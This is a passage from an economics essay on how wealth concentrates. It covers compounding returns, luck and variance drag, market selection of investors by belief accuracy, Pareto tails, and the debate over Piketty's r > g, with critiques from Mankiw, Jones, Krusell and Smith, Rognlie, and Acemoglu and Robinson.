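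The speed at which inequality has risen is a clue to how people differ. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) starts with the standard explanation of top incomes, in which everybody faces the same odds each year and the rich are those who have had a long run of luck. It then examines how quickly top incomes would pull away from the rest if luck became more variable. In its example, the variance of lasting changes in pay rises from 0.01 in 1973 to 0.025.

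Income inequality in the model changes far too slowly to match the United States, where the top 1 percent's share of income rose by at least 5 points within about four decades. With working lives of 30 years on average, the distribution as a whole takes about 20 years to get halfway to its new shape. Average income takes about 40 years to get halfway, and measures that give the most weight to the top take up to 100. A simplified version without luck shows why the top lags. If incomes start to grow 2.2 percent a year faster than the economy, somebody who starts work after the change needs about 105 years to reach ten times a starting income. Until then, the ratio between incomes above that level stays the same.

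Gabaix and colleagues could match the rise in American income inequality by adding people whose income grows much faster than others' for a while. In their calibration, the gap in annual growth between the two groups widens from 5 to 13 percentage points, and a fast spell lasts six years on average. Scale dependence raises inequality even faster, because if the market begins to pay more for the same differences in talent, every top income moves away from the rest at once. Gabaix and colleagues' numbers are for income, but they show that the same argument applies to wealth.

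The Swedish records support a large role for returns. Bach and colleagues calculated that if households had differed only in their starting wealth and in the returns they actually earned, the top 1 percent's share of wealth would have risen by 0.41 points a year. It actually rose by 0.32 points a year. In a separate simulation, which they described on VoxEU, the share of the top 0.01 percent grows by 4.5 percent a year if households simply reinvest what they earn. That pace can't continue for long, because a group that started with 5 percent of all wealth would own everything in less than 70 years.

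In the calibration of Gabaix and colleagues, fewer than one in a hundred spells of fast growth lasts 30 years. The gap between the top and the rest widens because new people keep having such spells, which fits the heavy turnover Gomez found on the *Forbes* list.

### A 1-point advantage over 30 and 100 years

In the Norwegian and Swedish estimates, the top 1 percent earn roughly 1 to 2 percentage points a year more than the middle. Between 2001 and 2008, the top 1 percent of Swedish households actually earned 1 point a year more than households just below the median. The table shows how a holder's share would change if the holder earned 1 point a year more than everyone else, or the 3.8 points more that Bach and colleagues estimate for the top 0.01 percent, and spent none of the difference.

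| Starting share | 1 point, 30 years | 1 point, 100 years | 3.8 points, 30 years | 3.8 points, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 10% | 13% | 23% | 26% | 83% |
| 50% | 57% | 73% | 76% | 98% |

An advantage of 1 percentage point in annual returns hardly matters within one person's lifetime, and even after a century a small holder would still have a small share. An advantage of 3.8 points would transform the distribution within a few generations. However, the 3.8-point figure overstates the difference in growth rates because it is measured before tax and ignores how large swings in returns reduce compound growth.

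Nobody has measured either advantage long enough to fill in the table from observed data. The Norwegian returns cover eleven years, the Indian ones nine and the Swedish ones eight. Over seven years, 39 percent of the Swedish households that began in the top 0.5 percent dropped out of it. If the same share of those remaining left in each later seven-year period, about 12 percent would still be there after 30 years. The real figure is probably higher, since households that have stayed a long time may be less likely to leave, and some that leave come back.

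Bach and colleagues also estimated how much households' average returns would differ over a generation, by extending the risks they saw in eight years of data. Within the top 0.01 percent, the standard deviation of these averages is 7.7 percentage points a year, mainly because so much of that wealth is in one or two private companies. Suppose two such households have independent, normally distributed average returns, and one has an expected return 1 point a year higher. That household would still finish the generation behind the other about 46 percent of the time.

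## Risk and luck: why a high average return may not win

A holder's wealth compounds more slowly when returns vary more from year to year, even if the average return stays the same. A fortune that gains 48 percent one year and loses 32 percent the next has an average return of 8 percent, but after two years it is only 0.6 percent larger, because 1.48 × 0.68 is about 1.006. A fortune that gains 21 percent and then loses 9 percent has an average return of 6 percent but ends up 10 percent larger.

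If each year's luck is independent of the last, long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance:

$$\text{growth} \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The first fortune above has a standard deviation of 40 percent, so it grows at about 0.08 − 0.16/2, or zero. The second has a standard deviation of 15 percent and grows at about 4.9 percent a year. Investors call the lost growth variance drag.

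*The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) derives this rate for a model in which wealth fluctuates continuously, and contrasts it with the growth of the average across many people. If many people each held the riskier fortune, their average wealth would still grow at 8 percent a year. After 30 years the average would be 11 times its starting value, but the median person would have gained nothing. Only about one person in seven would have done at least as well as the average, and after 100 years only about one in 44.

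Spreading wealth over many ventures removes most of the drag if their returns are independent. A holder might divide wealth equally among a hundred such ventures, each with an average return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 40 percent, and rebalance every year. The combined standard deviation would be 4 percent, and the holder's wealth would grow at about 7.9 percent a year. A family with everything in one company bears the full drag.

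### The Kelly rule

Gambling is the simplest case of deciding how much to risk. The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly proposed in 1956, is to stake the fraction of wealth that gives the highest expected growth rate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. The rule is then to stake 20 percent of wealth each time, which makes wealth grow by about 2 percent per toss. Staking 40 percent doubles the average gain, from 4 to 8 percent per toss, but wealth shrinks by about 0.2 percent per toss in the long run. Staking everything gives the highest average gain, 20 percent per toss, but almost certainly leads to ruin.

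An investor choosing between a safe and a risky asset can apply the same rule by dividing the risky asset's extra return by its variance. If the safe asset pays 2 percent, the rule puts 0.06/0.16, or 37.5 percent, of the investor's wealth in the asset with a mean return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 40 percent. The whole portfolio then grows at about 3.1 percent a year, compared with zero for holding only the risky asset. Small departures from the rule reduce growth only slightly, and an investor who buys half the recommended amount still gets three-quarters of the extra growth over the safe asset.

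In a market, the odds depend on other traders' bets. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, summarizes Blume and Easley's 1992 result that, if all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's rule requires, eventually hold all the wealth. When traders bet on which of several states will occur, following Kelly's rule means dividing their savings among the states in proportion to the true probabilities.

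Traders close to the rule outgrow those further from it, but they still lose to anyone who follows it exactly. This can happen very slowly, because the rate of loss rises with the square of the error. In the coin market described earlier, a trader who gave one side of a fair coin a 60 percent chance lost about 2 percent per period to a better-informed rival. A trader who gave it a 51 percent chance would lose only 0.02 percent per period, so the same decline would take about a hundred times as long.

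The rule gives the fastest growth, but a sensible person who dreads losses may prefer a smaller stake. Blume and Easley (2007) argue in *Market Competition and Selection* that such a trader can be fully rational and still lose everything to people whose behaviour no theory of rational choice would justify, if their bets happen to produce faster growth. De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that misinformed traders can earn more on average than well-informed ones by taking extra risk, but Blume and Easley object that a higher average return does not determine who survives.

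### Accurate beliefs and patience

The 1992 result takes saving rates as given. Sandroni, and later Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let traders choose how much to save. They assumed complete markets, in which people can bet on or insure against every possible event, and an economy whose output stays within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, survival depends on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient traders, only those with accurate beliefs keep a share of the wealth.

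Traders who disagree about which futures are likely sell each other claims on them. Each trader gives up consumption in futures that seem nearly impossible to them in exchange for more in futures that seem likely. Only one future happens, and the traders with correct beliefs hold most of the claims on it.

Patience can make up for wrong beliefs. The trader who thinks a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of heads would still win with a discount rate slightly more than 2 percentage points below everyone else's. The most patient holder in Becker's model could therefore lose to a somewhat less patient one with better forecasts.

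*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that a trader who learns from experience survives only if the total shortfall in the logarithm of their wealth, relative to each competitor, stays below some fixed limit. A trader whose mistakes shrink toward zero can still fail if they shrink too slowly for that total to stay finite. A Bayesian trader, who starts with a list of possible models and shifts weight toward those that predict well, drives out such a slow learner if the correct model is on the list. Easley and colleagues find that the Bayesian is driven out instead if the list contains only models that are close to correct.

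Traders with accurate beliefs can also lose when some risks cannot be traded. Blume and Easley describe a market in which overoptimistic buyers push up the price of an asset. The accurate traders see that it is a poor investment, so they sensibly consume more now. As a result, they save less than the optimists and eventually have nothing.

### How a misinformed holder can survive

Even with complete markets, the argument that holders with accurate beliefs win in the long run depends on an assumption about preferences. Standard models use a single number for both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to postpone consumption when returns look good. Borovička (2020) separated the two in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* and found that, for a broad range of plausible preferences, holders with less accurate beliefs survive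 alongside the better informed or end up with all the wealth.

When a misinformed holder has only a tiny share of wealth, market prices reflect other people's beliefs, so many bets look like bargains to that holder. Expecting high returns, the holder may save more, and Borovička's 2013 draft of the paper describes how such a holder can "outsave" extinction. The better-informed holder would also save more after a run of bad luck, so both can survive.

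In an example calculated from the formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on Borovička's model, two holders bet on a yearly shock that has no effect on output. One of them overestimates the shock's average by half a standard deviation. Risk aversion is 5 on the usual scale, and people plan for 1.5 points more consumption growth for each extra point of expected return. When the misinformed holder is small, losing bets slow that holder's growth by 0.5 points a year, but extra saving adds 1.25 points, for a net gain of 0.75 points. Under the standard assumption, the same risk aversion would imply a response of only 0.2 points. Lower saving would then reduce the holder's growth by 2 points a year. With the losing bets, the holder would fall behind by 2.5 points a year, and their share of wealth would shrink toward zero.

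Real investors may not respond this strongly to expected returns. Borovička's model also has cases in which one of the two holders ends up with everything. If people dislike risk only slightly, a holder whose share of wealth has fallen takes increasingly volatile positions, which make further losses likely. Either holder can then win, however accurate their beliefs. If people dislike risk strongly enough, the more optimistic holder wins even with worse forecasts, because optimists own more of the assets that pay a premium for risk.

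### How long selection takes

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) examines investors who misjudge the economy's average growth rate. If they are otherwise like everyone else, they eventually lose their wealth, but Yan considers the process far too slow to rely on. Suppose the growth rate has a standard deviation of 3 percent, risk aversion is 3, and some investors overestimate average growth by half a percentage point. In a model of this type, their consumption relative to that of accurate investors falls by about 0.46 percent a year. If they start with half of all consumption, their share takes about 475 years to fall to 10 percent and nearly 1,000 to fall to 1 percent.

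Over such periods, small differences in taste can matter more than beliefs. Yan ranks investors by a survival index that rises with their discount rate, their risk aversion and the size of their error, and the investor with the lowest index wins. In the example, the error adds about 1.4 percentage points to the index, so a discount rate 1.5 points lower would more than cancel it. Risk aversion raises the index because, in a growing economy, more risk-averse investors are also less willing to save for a future in which they will be richer anyway. At 2 percent growth, one extra unit of risk aversion raises the index as much as a discount rate 2 points higher.

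Yan's investors can be wrong about only one thing. In *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, Fedyk and Walden note that earlier research found market selection takes hundreds of years, and show that it can be much faster when investors can bet on many different events. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), an investor who misjudges the expected returns of many assets by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of their wealth in about 25 years. That is a growth gap of roughly 12 percentage points a year, and it is so large because the losses from many separate bad bets add up.

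Such rapid ruin requires investors to act on all their mistaken opinions. Anyone who buys a small slice of the whole market earns the average return, and keeps the same share of market wealth by spending at the average rate. Fast selection can also favour investors with mistaken beliefs. In a preliminary draft of *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Agents and Long-Run Risk*, Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms (2016) use preferences like Borovička's and find that investors who underestimate how long good and bad spells in the economy last come to dominate rather quickly.

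### What luck does without any difference in skill

Wealth can also become concentrated when nobody has an advantage. Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, model households that live forever and are equally patient and able, but each has its own luck with investments. Without taxes, transfers or limits on what passes between generations, the richest households end up with all the wealth.

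Returns compound, so if everyone starts with the same wealth, the logarithm of wealth after $T$ years follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. This curve widens over time, so the people in its upper tail hold a growing share of total wealth. The table shows the share that the luckiest 1 percent of a very large population would own.

| Standard deviation of yearly returns | After 30 years | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years |
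|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 37% |
| 20% | 11% | 37% | 69% | 95% |
| 40% | 45% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

Only luck that differs between holders affects their shares. A crash that halves every portfolio leaves all shares unchanged, so if everyone kept their savings in the same index fund, luck would cause almost no concentration, and the population would be far above the top row.

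*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that the share of wealth held by any top fraction of the population, however small, tends to 100 percent over time. The members of that group still change. *Financial accumulation implies ever-increasing wealth inequality* (2018) finds that, with compound returns, one individual owns nearly everything most of the time, but over very long periods the fortune passes from one lucky person to another. If people earned returns only on their original stake, shares would instead settle at values that depend on everyone's initial wealth.

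Luck can even beat skill if there are enough unskilled people with different opinions. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) gives the example of traders betting on a series of fair coin tosses, with one trader certain of each possible sequence. With ten tosses there are 1,024 traders, one of whom must be right and collects the stakes of the other 1,023.

Massari's main example is a market where insiders know the true odds at every step, while outsiders each hold a fixed guess and together cover every possible guess. If traders are only mildly averse to risk, the outsiders as a group save more because each expects high returns, and the insiders' share of wealth falls toward zero. Among the outsiders, the wealth goes to those whose guess happened to match events. Market prices still end up accurate, so accurate prices do not prove that skilled people own the wealth.

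### The Pareto tail

In real economies, people die, newcomers arrive and money changes hands, all of which pull fortunes back toward the average. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) treats taxes and redistribution as a force of this kind. When luck spreads fortunes apart and such a force pulls them together, the distribution of wealth can settle into a stable shape with a Pareto tail.

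In a Pareto tail, the number of people with wealth above $w$ is proportional to $w^{-\zeta}$, so multiplying the threshold by a given factor always reduces that number by the same proportion. If the exponent $\zeta$ is 1.5, about 35 percent of the people with more than 10 million dollars have more than 20 million, and about 35 percent of those with more than a billion have more than 2 billion. A lower exponent means more inequality. If the whole distribution followed this pattern, the top 1 percent would own 10 percent of all wealth with an exponent of 2 and about 22 percent with an exponent of 1.5, and their share would approach 100 percent as the exponent approached 1.

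A simple case shows what sets the exponent. Suppose a fraction $d$ of holders die each year, their wealth goes in equal parts to the newcomers who replace them, and the living differ only in luck. Luck thickens the tail and deaths thin it out, and the two balance when

$$\zeta(\zeta - 1) = \frac{2d}{\sigma^2}.$$

If 2 percent of holders die each year, the exponent is about 1.6 with a standard deviation of 20 percent and about 1.3 with one of 30 percent. If deaths stop, the exponent falls to 1 and the top owns everything, as in the table above. The gap between the return on wealth and economic growth also affects the exponent.

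*A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for households with limited lifespans. Inequality depends on how exposed each household is to its own investment luck and how strongly wealth reverts toward the average. Stronger reversion lowers inequality and makes households change rank more often.

Trade, like death, can keep one holder from ending up with almost everything. In *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 2000), fortunes fluctuate at random and people spend part of their wealth on what others produce. If everybody trades with everybody else, the wealth distribution always has a stable Pareto tail with an exponent above 1. With random fluctuations of roughly 10 percent a year and about 1 percent of wealth changing hands, the exponent is 2, and rich and poor switch places over about 100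 years.

The outcome changes if people have few trading partners. Bouchaud and Mézard simulated a population in which each person trades with four others on average. When trade is too weak compared with the fluctuations, the exponent drops below 1 and a handful of people hold a large part of all wealth, however big the population is. They call this wealth condensation, and it also occurs in any large population whose members trade only with their neighbours along a line. The model leaves out wages, saving decisions and differences in skill, so its figures are only illustrative. Still, it shows that luck alone need not produce dominance if enough wealth circulates widely.

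### Naming the winner in advance

The wealth distribution can keep a stable Pareto tail even when the people in it change often, as they do on the *Forbes* list. Someone will always be the richest, and people who study the winners will find bold decisions and good timing even if luck made all the difference. Predicting who will be on top requires a difference in growth rates large enough to outweigh the noise.

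Suppose two holders start with equal wealth and have independent luck, but one has a higher long-run growth rate after variance drag. That holder's growth advantage accumulates in proportion to time, while the noise grows with the square root of time, so the faster-growing holder becomes more likely to be ahead as the years pass. The table shows how long it takes for that probability to reach 90 percent.

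| Growth gap | Returns vary by 10% | by 20% | by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 330 years | 1,310 years | 5,260 years |
| 2 points | 82 years | 330 years | 1,310 years |
| 5 points | 13 years | 53 years | 210 years |

A holder who must beat many rivals needs still longer, because even the luckiest of them has to be beaten. Against a thousand equal rivals, with a gap of 2 points and returns that vary by 20 percent, the favourite needs about 1,000 years to have an even chance of leading them all. Past returns are little help in identifying the favourite. With the same gap and variation, it would take about 800 years of data to clearly distinguish the difference between two holders' returns from chance.

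Forecasts are safer for large groups than for individuals because luck averages out, but a group can grow much faster than its typical member. Suppose a million people earn annual returns that average 8 percent with a standard deviation of 40 percent, and another million earn returns that average 6 percent with a standard deviation of 15 percent. If both groups start with the same wealth and everyone's luck is independent, the risk-takers can expect to own nearly 90 percent of the total after a century. The median risk-taker, however, will be no richer than at the start, while the median member of the cautious group will have about 130 times as much. Around 30 people will hold half of the risk-takers' wealth. The group keeps its higher growth rate only while it is large enough to include people with such extreme luck, which for a million people is roughly the first 170 years.

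## Return on wealth, economic growth and the pay of labour

Patience, skill and luck help one fortune outgrow another, but Piketty's best-known argument is that all large fortunes can gain at once when the return on wealth, *r*, exceeds the economy's growth rate, *g*. He estimates that land in farming societies paid its owners 4 or 5 percent a year while output hardly grew. If owners reinvested even a modest part of their rents, their fortunes grew faster than other people's incomes. Wealth accumulated in the past therefore grew relative to what people could save from their pay, and heirs did better than people who relied on their earnings.

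Piketty thinks that two world wars, the Depression, high taxes and unusually fast growth interrupted this process in the 20th century. In his view, wealth is less unequal today than it was before 1914 mainly because too little time has passed since 1945 for it to concentrate again. If growth slows and governments let taxes on capital fall, he expects inheritance to regain much of its old importance.

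### Returns and top shares since 1800

Jordà, Knoll, Kuvshinov, Schularick and Taylor reconstructed market returns on shares, housing, government bonds and short-term bills in the advanced economies since 1870. Shares and housing each earned about 7 percent a year after inflation, according to Taylor (2019), in *The Rate of Return on Everything*. Across all four kinds of asset, the return on wealth was about twice the growth rate of the economy. The gap between the two averaged 5 percentage points before the Second World War, excluding the First World War. It narrowed to 2 points in the 1970s and had widened again to 3 to 4 points when Taylor wrote. These gaps are larger than Piketty's, and the return on wealth exceeded growth except in or around wartime.

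Safe assets earned much less, only 1 to 3 percent in most peacetime periods. The return can therefore exceed growth for landlords and shareholders but not for people with bank deposits. Brad DeLong points out in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* that economists also use "*r* > *g*" for the separate question of whether the safe interest rate makes government debt hard to sustain.

Piketty's estimates of the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent are roughly as follows:

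| | 1810 | 1910 | 1970 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 45% | 60% | 22% | 24% |
| Britain | 55% | 69% | 23% | 28% |
| United States | 25% | 45% | 28% | 34% |

Jones (2014) notes in *Pareto and Piketty* that Saez and Zucman's later figures for the United States in 2010 are higher, at about 40 percent. Waldenström (2024) finds in *Wealth and History* that wealth concentration remains near its historical low in Europe and has been rising in the United States.

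Top wealth shares rose in the century before 1910, when conditions most favoured Piketty's mechanism. But the rise required the wealth of the top 1 percent to grow only about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's in France and Britain, and about 0.9 points faster in the United States. Most of the difference between the return on wealth and the economic growth rate did not translate into faster growth in the wealth of the rich relative to everyone else's.

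### What owners must do to keep up

A return above the growth rate does not by itself change anybody's share of wealth. Suppose everybody earns a 6 percent return on their wealth and spends 4 percent of their wealth each year, in an economy that grows at 2 percent. Every fortune then grows at 2 percent, so each share stays the same.

Standard theory predicts that the return on wealth stays permanently above the growth rate. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2015) point out that if all households are alike, the return equals their discount rate plus a multiple of the growth rate. If that multiple is 1 and the discount rate is 3 percent, the return is always 3 percentage points above growth. Households spend those 3 points and reinvest the rest. A return below growth would suggest that the economy had so much capital that people could consume more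 at every date by saving less.

Mankiw (2015), in *Yes, r > g. So What?*, asks how far the return on wealth would have to exceed economic growth for a family's fortune to keep outgrowing the economy, in what Piketty calls an "endless inegalitarian spiral". From the return, Mankiw subtracts 3 points a year for what a wealthy family spends, 2 for the division of its wealth among a growing number of descendants, and 2 for taxes. Each descendant's wealth then grows at *r* − 7 percent, so the return would have to exceed growth by more than 7 points. The average gap was smaller than that even before the Second World War.

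The threshold of 7 points depends on how much a family spends, how many heirs it has and how much tax it pays. A holder of 10 billion dollars would have to spend 300 million a year to reach 3 percent. If a family spends half a percent, has one heir in each generation and loses 1 percent a year to tax, its fortune can keep pace with the economy with a gap of only 1.5 points between *r* and *g*. The largest fortunes also tend to earn more than the average return. Mankiw's calculation shows that *r* above *g* does not guarantee every rich family a growing share of wealth, but it leaves open whether a few frugal dynasties could achieve one.

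Piketty's position is less extreme than the phrase about a spiral suggests. As Acemoglu and Robinson note, he writes elsewhere in the book that the distribution of wealth tends toward a long-run equilibrium, and that a larger gap between *r* and *g* makes this equilibrium more unequal. He therefore predicts high but stable inequality.

### How the gap thickens the top tail

Jones derives such an equilibrium from a model without wages or luck. People spend a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of their wealth each year and pay a fraction $\tau$ in wealth tax, so a person's wealth relative to the average grows at $r - g - \tau - \alpha$, where $g$ is growth per person. A fraction $d$ of people die each year, the population grows at rate $n$, and newcomers share the wealth of the dead equally. Those who live longest end up richest, and the top of the distribution follows a Pareto tail whose exponent $\zeta$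 satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\zeta} = \frac{r-g-\tau-\alpha}{n+d}.$$

Suppose the return is 6 percent, growth is 2 percent, the tax takes 0.5 percent and people spend 2.5 percent. Wealth then grows 1 percent a year faster than the average. If 1 percent of people die each year and the population also grows by 1 percent, the exponent is 2 and the top 1 percent own 10 percent of all wealth. If growth fell to 1.5 percent and nothing else changed, their share under the formula would be about 32 percent, and at 1 percent growth it would approach 100 percent. In this example, dominance requires a gap of 5 points between *r* and *g*, which is the sum of the rates of tax, spending, deaths and population growth.

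These large effects depend on growth changing while the return on wealth and the rate of spending stay fixed. In Jones's model, the wealth of people already alive can grow faster than average wealth only because newcomers start with less than the average. When the population grows by 1 percent a year, this dilution slows the growth of average wealth by exactly 1 percentage point, so the living cannot all outgrow the average by 1.5 points. The return has to fall or spending has to rise until they outgrow it by only 1 point.

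When Jones lets them adjust, the right-hand side becomes $n/(n+d)$. The top 1 percent keep their 10 percent whatever the growth rate, and the wealth tax also drops out of the formula. Without population growth, everybody would own the same amount, although the return would still exceed growth. Faster population growth would increase inequality, whereas Piketty expects more children to break up fortunes. This version of the model is too simple to describe any country, since it leaves out luck, unequal bequests and wages. Jones thinks that Piketty is right about the link between *r* − *g* and top wealth, but that this link does not imply that slower growth will raise inequality.

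Taylor's data give some support to this caution. If the return had stayed constant while growth varied, the gap between them would have widened whenever growth slowed. Taylor reports no systematic relationship between the gap and the growth rate, which suggests that returns have tended to rise and fall with growth.

### Slow growth and the stock of capital

Piketty also expects slow growth to increase the capital share of national income. By definition, this share equals the return on capital multiplied by the ratio of capital to yearly income. In his second formula, that ratio tends to *s*/*g*, where *s* is the saving rate after replacing worn-out capital. If people save 10 percent and the economy grows at 2 percent, capital settles at five years' income. With a return of 6 percent, the capital share is 30 percent. If growth halved, capital would rise to ten years' income, and its share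 would be 60 percent if the return did not fall.

Krusell and Smith (2014) argue in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?* that the second formula relies on a strong implicit assumption about saving. As the capital stock grows, more of each year's output goes into repairs and replacements, so people must set aside a growing share of output to keep saving 10 percent on top of that. If capital wears out at 5 percent a year, they must save 28 percent of total output when growth is 2 percent, 40 percent when it is 1 percent, and nearly 100 percent as growth approaches zero, leaving almost nothing to consume.

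Textbook models usually hold the saving rate before depreciation constant instead. In the same example, a drop in growth from 2 to 1 percent then raises capital from five years' income to about six, not ten. Jones gives an extreme case in which total growth falls from 3 percent to zero. With depreciation at 7 percent, capital rises by only about 40 percent relative to output.

DeLong objected in Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"* that Krusell and Smith had assumed 10 percent depreciation when 3 or 5 percent would be realistic, and that this makes a huge difference. At 3 percent, Jones's extreme case would double the ratio. Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014) replied that, at any positive depreciation rate, Piketty's saving rule eventually requires people to invest all of GDP.

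Both points are correct, and the dispute matters most when growth is close to zero. In his central forecast, Piketty assumed growth of about 1.5 percent and saving of about 10 percent, which would bring world capital to nearly seven years of income. With the numbers above, the textbook assumption gives about five and a half years. Krusell and Smith's objection weakens the forecast of a moderate rise in the capital-income ratio and refutes the claim that the ratio would explode.

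### Wages as a brake on accumulation

A larger capital stock increases capital's share of income only if the return does not fall too much. As in Ramsey's model, the return falls as capital accumulates, while wages rise because each worker has more equipment. How much each changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace labour with capital. At an elasticity of 1, the capital share stays the same as capital accumulates. The share falls if the elasticity is below 1, when capital and labour are called gross complements, and rises if it is above 1, when they are called gross substitutes.

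The table shows what happens if capital per worker doubles while technology stays the same. It starts from a capital share of 30 percent and a return of 6 percent, and it leaves out depreciation.

| Elasticity | New capital share | New return | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.9% | +48% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 3.5% | +25% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 3.7% | +23% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4.4% | +16% |

The return falls and wages rise in every row, so accumulation tends to close the gap between *r* and *g* even when capital and labour are gross substitutes. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gap closes almost at once, and most of the gain from owners' further saving goes to workers. If machines could do every job, accumulation would no longer close the gap in this way.

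Piketty's evidence for an elasticity above 1 comes from long historical series. Capital in France and Britain was worth about seven years' income in the late 19th century, about three after the First World War and about six by 2010. The capital share also fell and later recovered, whereas it should have moved in the opposite direction if accumulation lowered it. Piketty estimates an elasticity of 1.3 to 1.6 and argues that, over long periods, people find new uses for capital. The rise in the capital share since the 1970s was widespread. Conversable Economist's *Digging into Capital and Labor Income Shares* (2015) quotes OECD figures showing that the labour share fell in 26 of 30 developed economies between 1990 and 2009, and that the median fell from 66.1 to 61.7 percent.

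Most direct estimates of the elasticity are lower than Piketty's. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and finds that estimates differ mainly because researchers model technological change differently. If technology makes labour more productive while capital accumulates, both affect wages, and the estimate depends heavily on how a researcher separates the two effects.

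In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies, which average 0.9. They attribute the high average to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that leave out the equation linking the return on capital to the amount of capital. After correcting for all three, they estimate the elasticity at 0.3.

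Acemoglu and Robinson mention one recent study, by Karabarbounis and Neiman, that finds an elasticity above 1. It compares long-run changes in the price of investment goods across countries, a method that Gechert and colleagues found raises estimates. But Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the long-run elasticity may really be higher, because firms invent new ways to use cheap capital given enough time. This is close to Piketty's argument about new uses, and estimates that hold technology fixed cannot rule it out. For the production methods of the past half-century, though, the evidence favours the view that capital and labour are gross complements.

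### Depreciation and housing

Piketty's prediction might fail even with an elasticity somewhat above 1, because owners can spend or reinvest only what remains after depreciation. Suppose capital earns 11 percent before depreciation and loses 5 percent to wear, leaving a net return of 6 percent. If the capital stock grows by half and the return before depreciation drops to 8 percent, total capital income before depreciation rises by 9 percent. But the net return halves to 3 percent, so the owners' net income falls by a quarter. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, stresses this distinction between income before and after depreciation, and concludes that further accumulation would most likely lower the net capital share.

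Rognlie also subtracted depreciation from the capital share in seven large developed economies. Short-lived capital such as software has become more important, so figures before depreciation exaggerate how much owners have gained. The net capital share fell until the 1970s and then rose by a similar amount. It ended higher than in 1948, but Rognlie found that the whole increase came from housing. All other sectors contributed nothing or slightly reduced the share. In the United States, income from housing rose from around 3 percent of total income in 1950 to 7 percent in 2014.

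Jones reports that the value of French housing rose from 85 percent of national income in 1950 to 371 percent in 2010, and cites work by Bonnet and colleagues showing that recent increases came mainly from higher prices, not more housing. Excluding land and housing, the ratio of capital to output in France and Britain was lower in 2010 than in several decades of the 19th century.

These findings weaken Piketty's historical evidence that capital easily substitutes for labour. A rise in house prices increases both the value of capital and the income from it, even if no machine has replaced a worker. Land creates the same problem in the earlier data. British land rents fell from around 20 percent of national income in the 18th and early 19th centuries to 2 percent by 1910, which hid a rise in income from other capital. In 2015, Piketty conceded that a single elasticity cannot explain the record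 when he replied that the right model of recent decades would have several sectors, large changes in relative prices and shifts in bargaining power between owners and workers.

Whether a fortune consists of factories or city land may matter little for the distribution of wealth. Jones shows that the link between *r* − *g* and the top tail is the same for an asset in fixed supply. An owner of scarce land can also gain when other people accumulate capital, since they bid up rents. The capital accumulation that lowers the return on machines and raises wages may therefore benefit landlords as well.

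### A test across countries

Piketty's book presents long series for returns, growth and inequality, but Acemoglu and Robinson complain that it never checks whether *r* − *g* and inequality move together. They ran that check with data on up to 28 countries, measuring inequality by the top 1 percent's share of national income. Their regressions remove permanent differences between countries and changes common to all of them in a given year. If Piketty is right, the top 1 percent's share should be higher when a country's *r* − *g* is larger.

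They measured the gap in three ways. The first assumes all countries face the same return, so only growth differs between them, and goes back to the late 19th century. The second uses yields on long-term government bonds after inflation, and the third estimates the return on capital from national accounts. With yearly data, the first measure has no clear relationship with top shares in the simplest regression, and a slightly negative one when the regression controls for past top shares. With bond yields, a gap 1 point larger goes with a top share about 0.04 to 0.07 points lower. The third measure gives mixed results. Over periods of 10 and 20 years, none of the relationships is statistically significant, though those based on the third measure are all positive.

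The results are evidence against a strong, quick effect of *r* − *g* on top incomes, but weaker evidence about its effect on wealth. Jones notes that much of the recent rise in top American incomes came from pay and business income, which Piketty has since said he does not try to explain with *r* − *g*. Gabaix and colleagues showed that the top of a distribution can also take many decades to respond to a change. The 20-year regressions have as few as 43 observations. Acemoglu and Robinson do not claim to have measured a causal effect. They think a higher return probably does tend to increase inequality, but they conclude that other forces have mattered more.

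Acemoglu and Robinson put politics and institutions first among those forces, and cite earlier predictions that failed because they ignored politics and institutions. Ricardo, writing in 1817 after years of rising rents, expected landowners to take an ever larger share of British income, but land's share soon began to fall. Marx expected workers to lose out. The labour share in Britain had dropped below half by 1870, but it later rose to two-thirds. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the recovery partly to technology that increased the demand for labour and partly to wider voting rights, factory laws and the end of legal penalties for workers who left their jobs.

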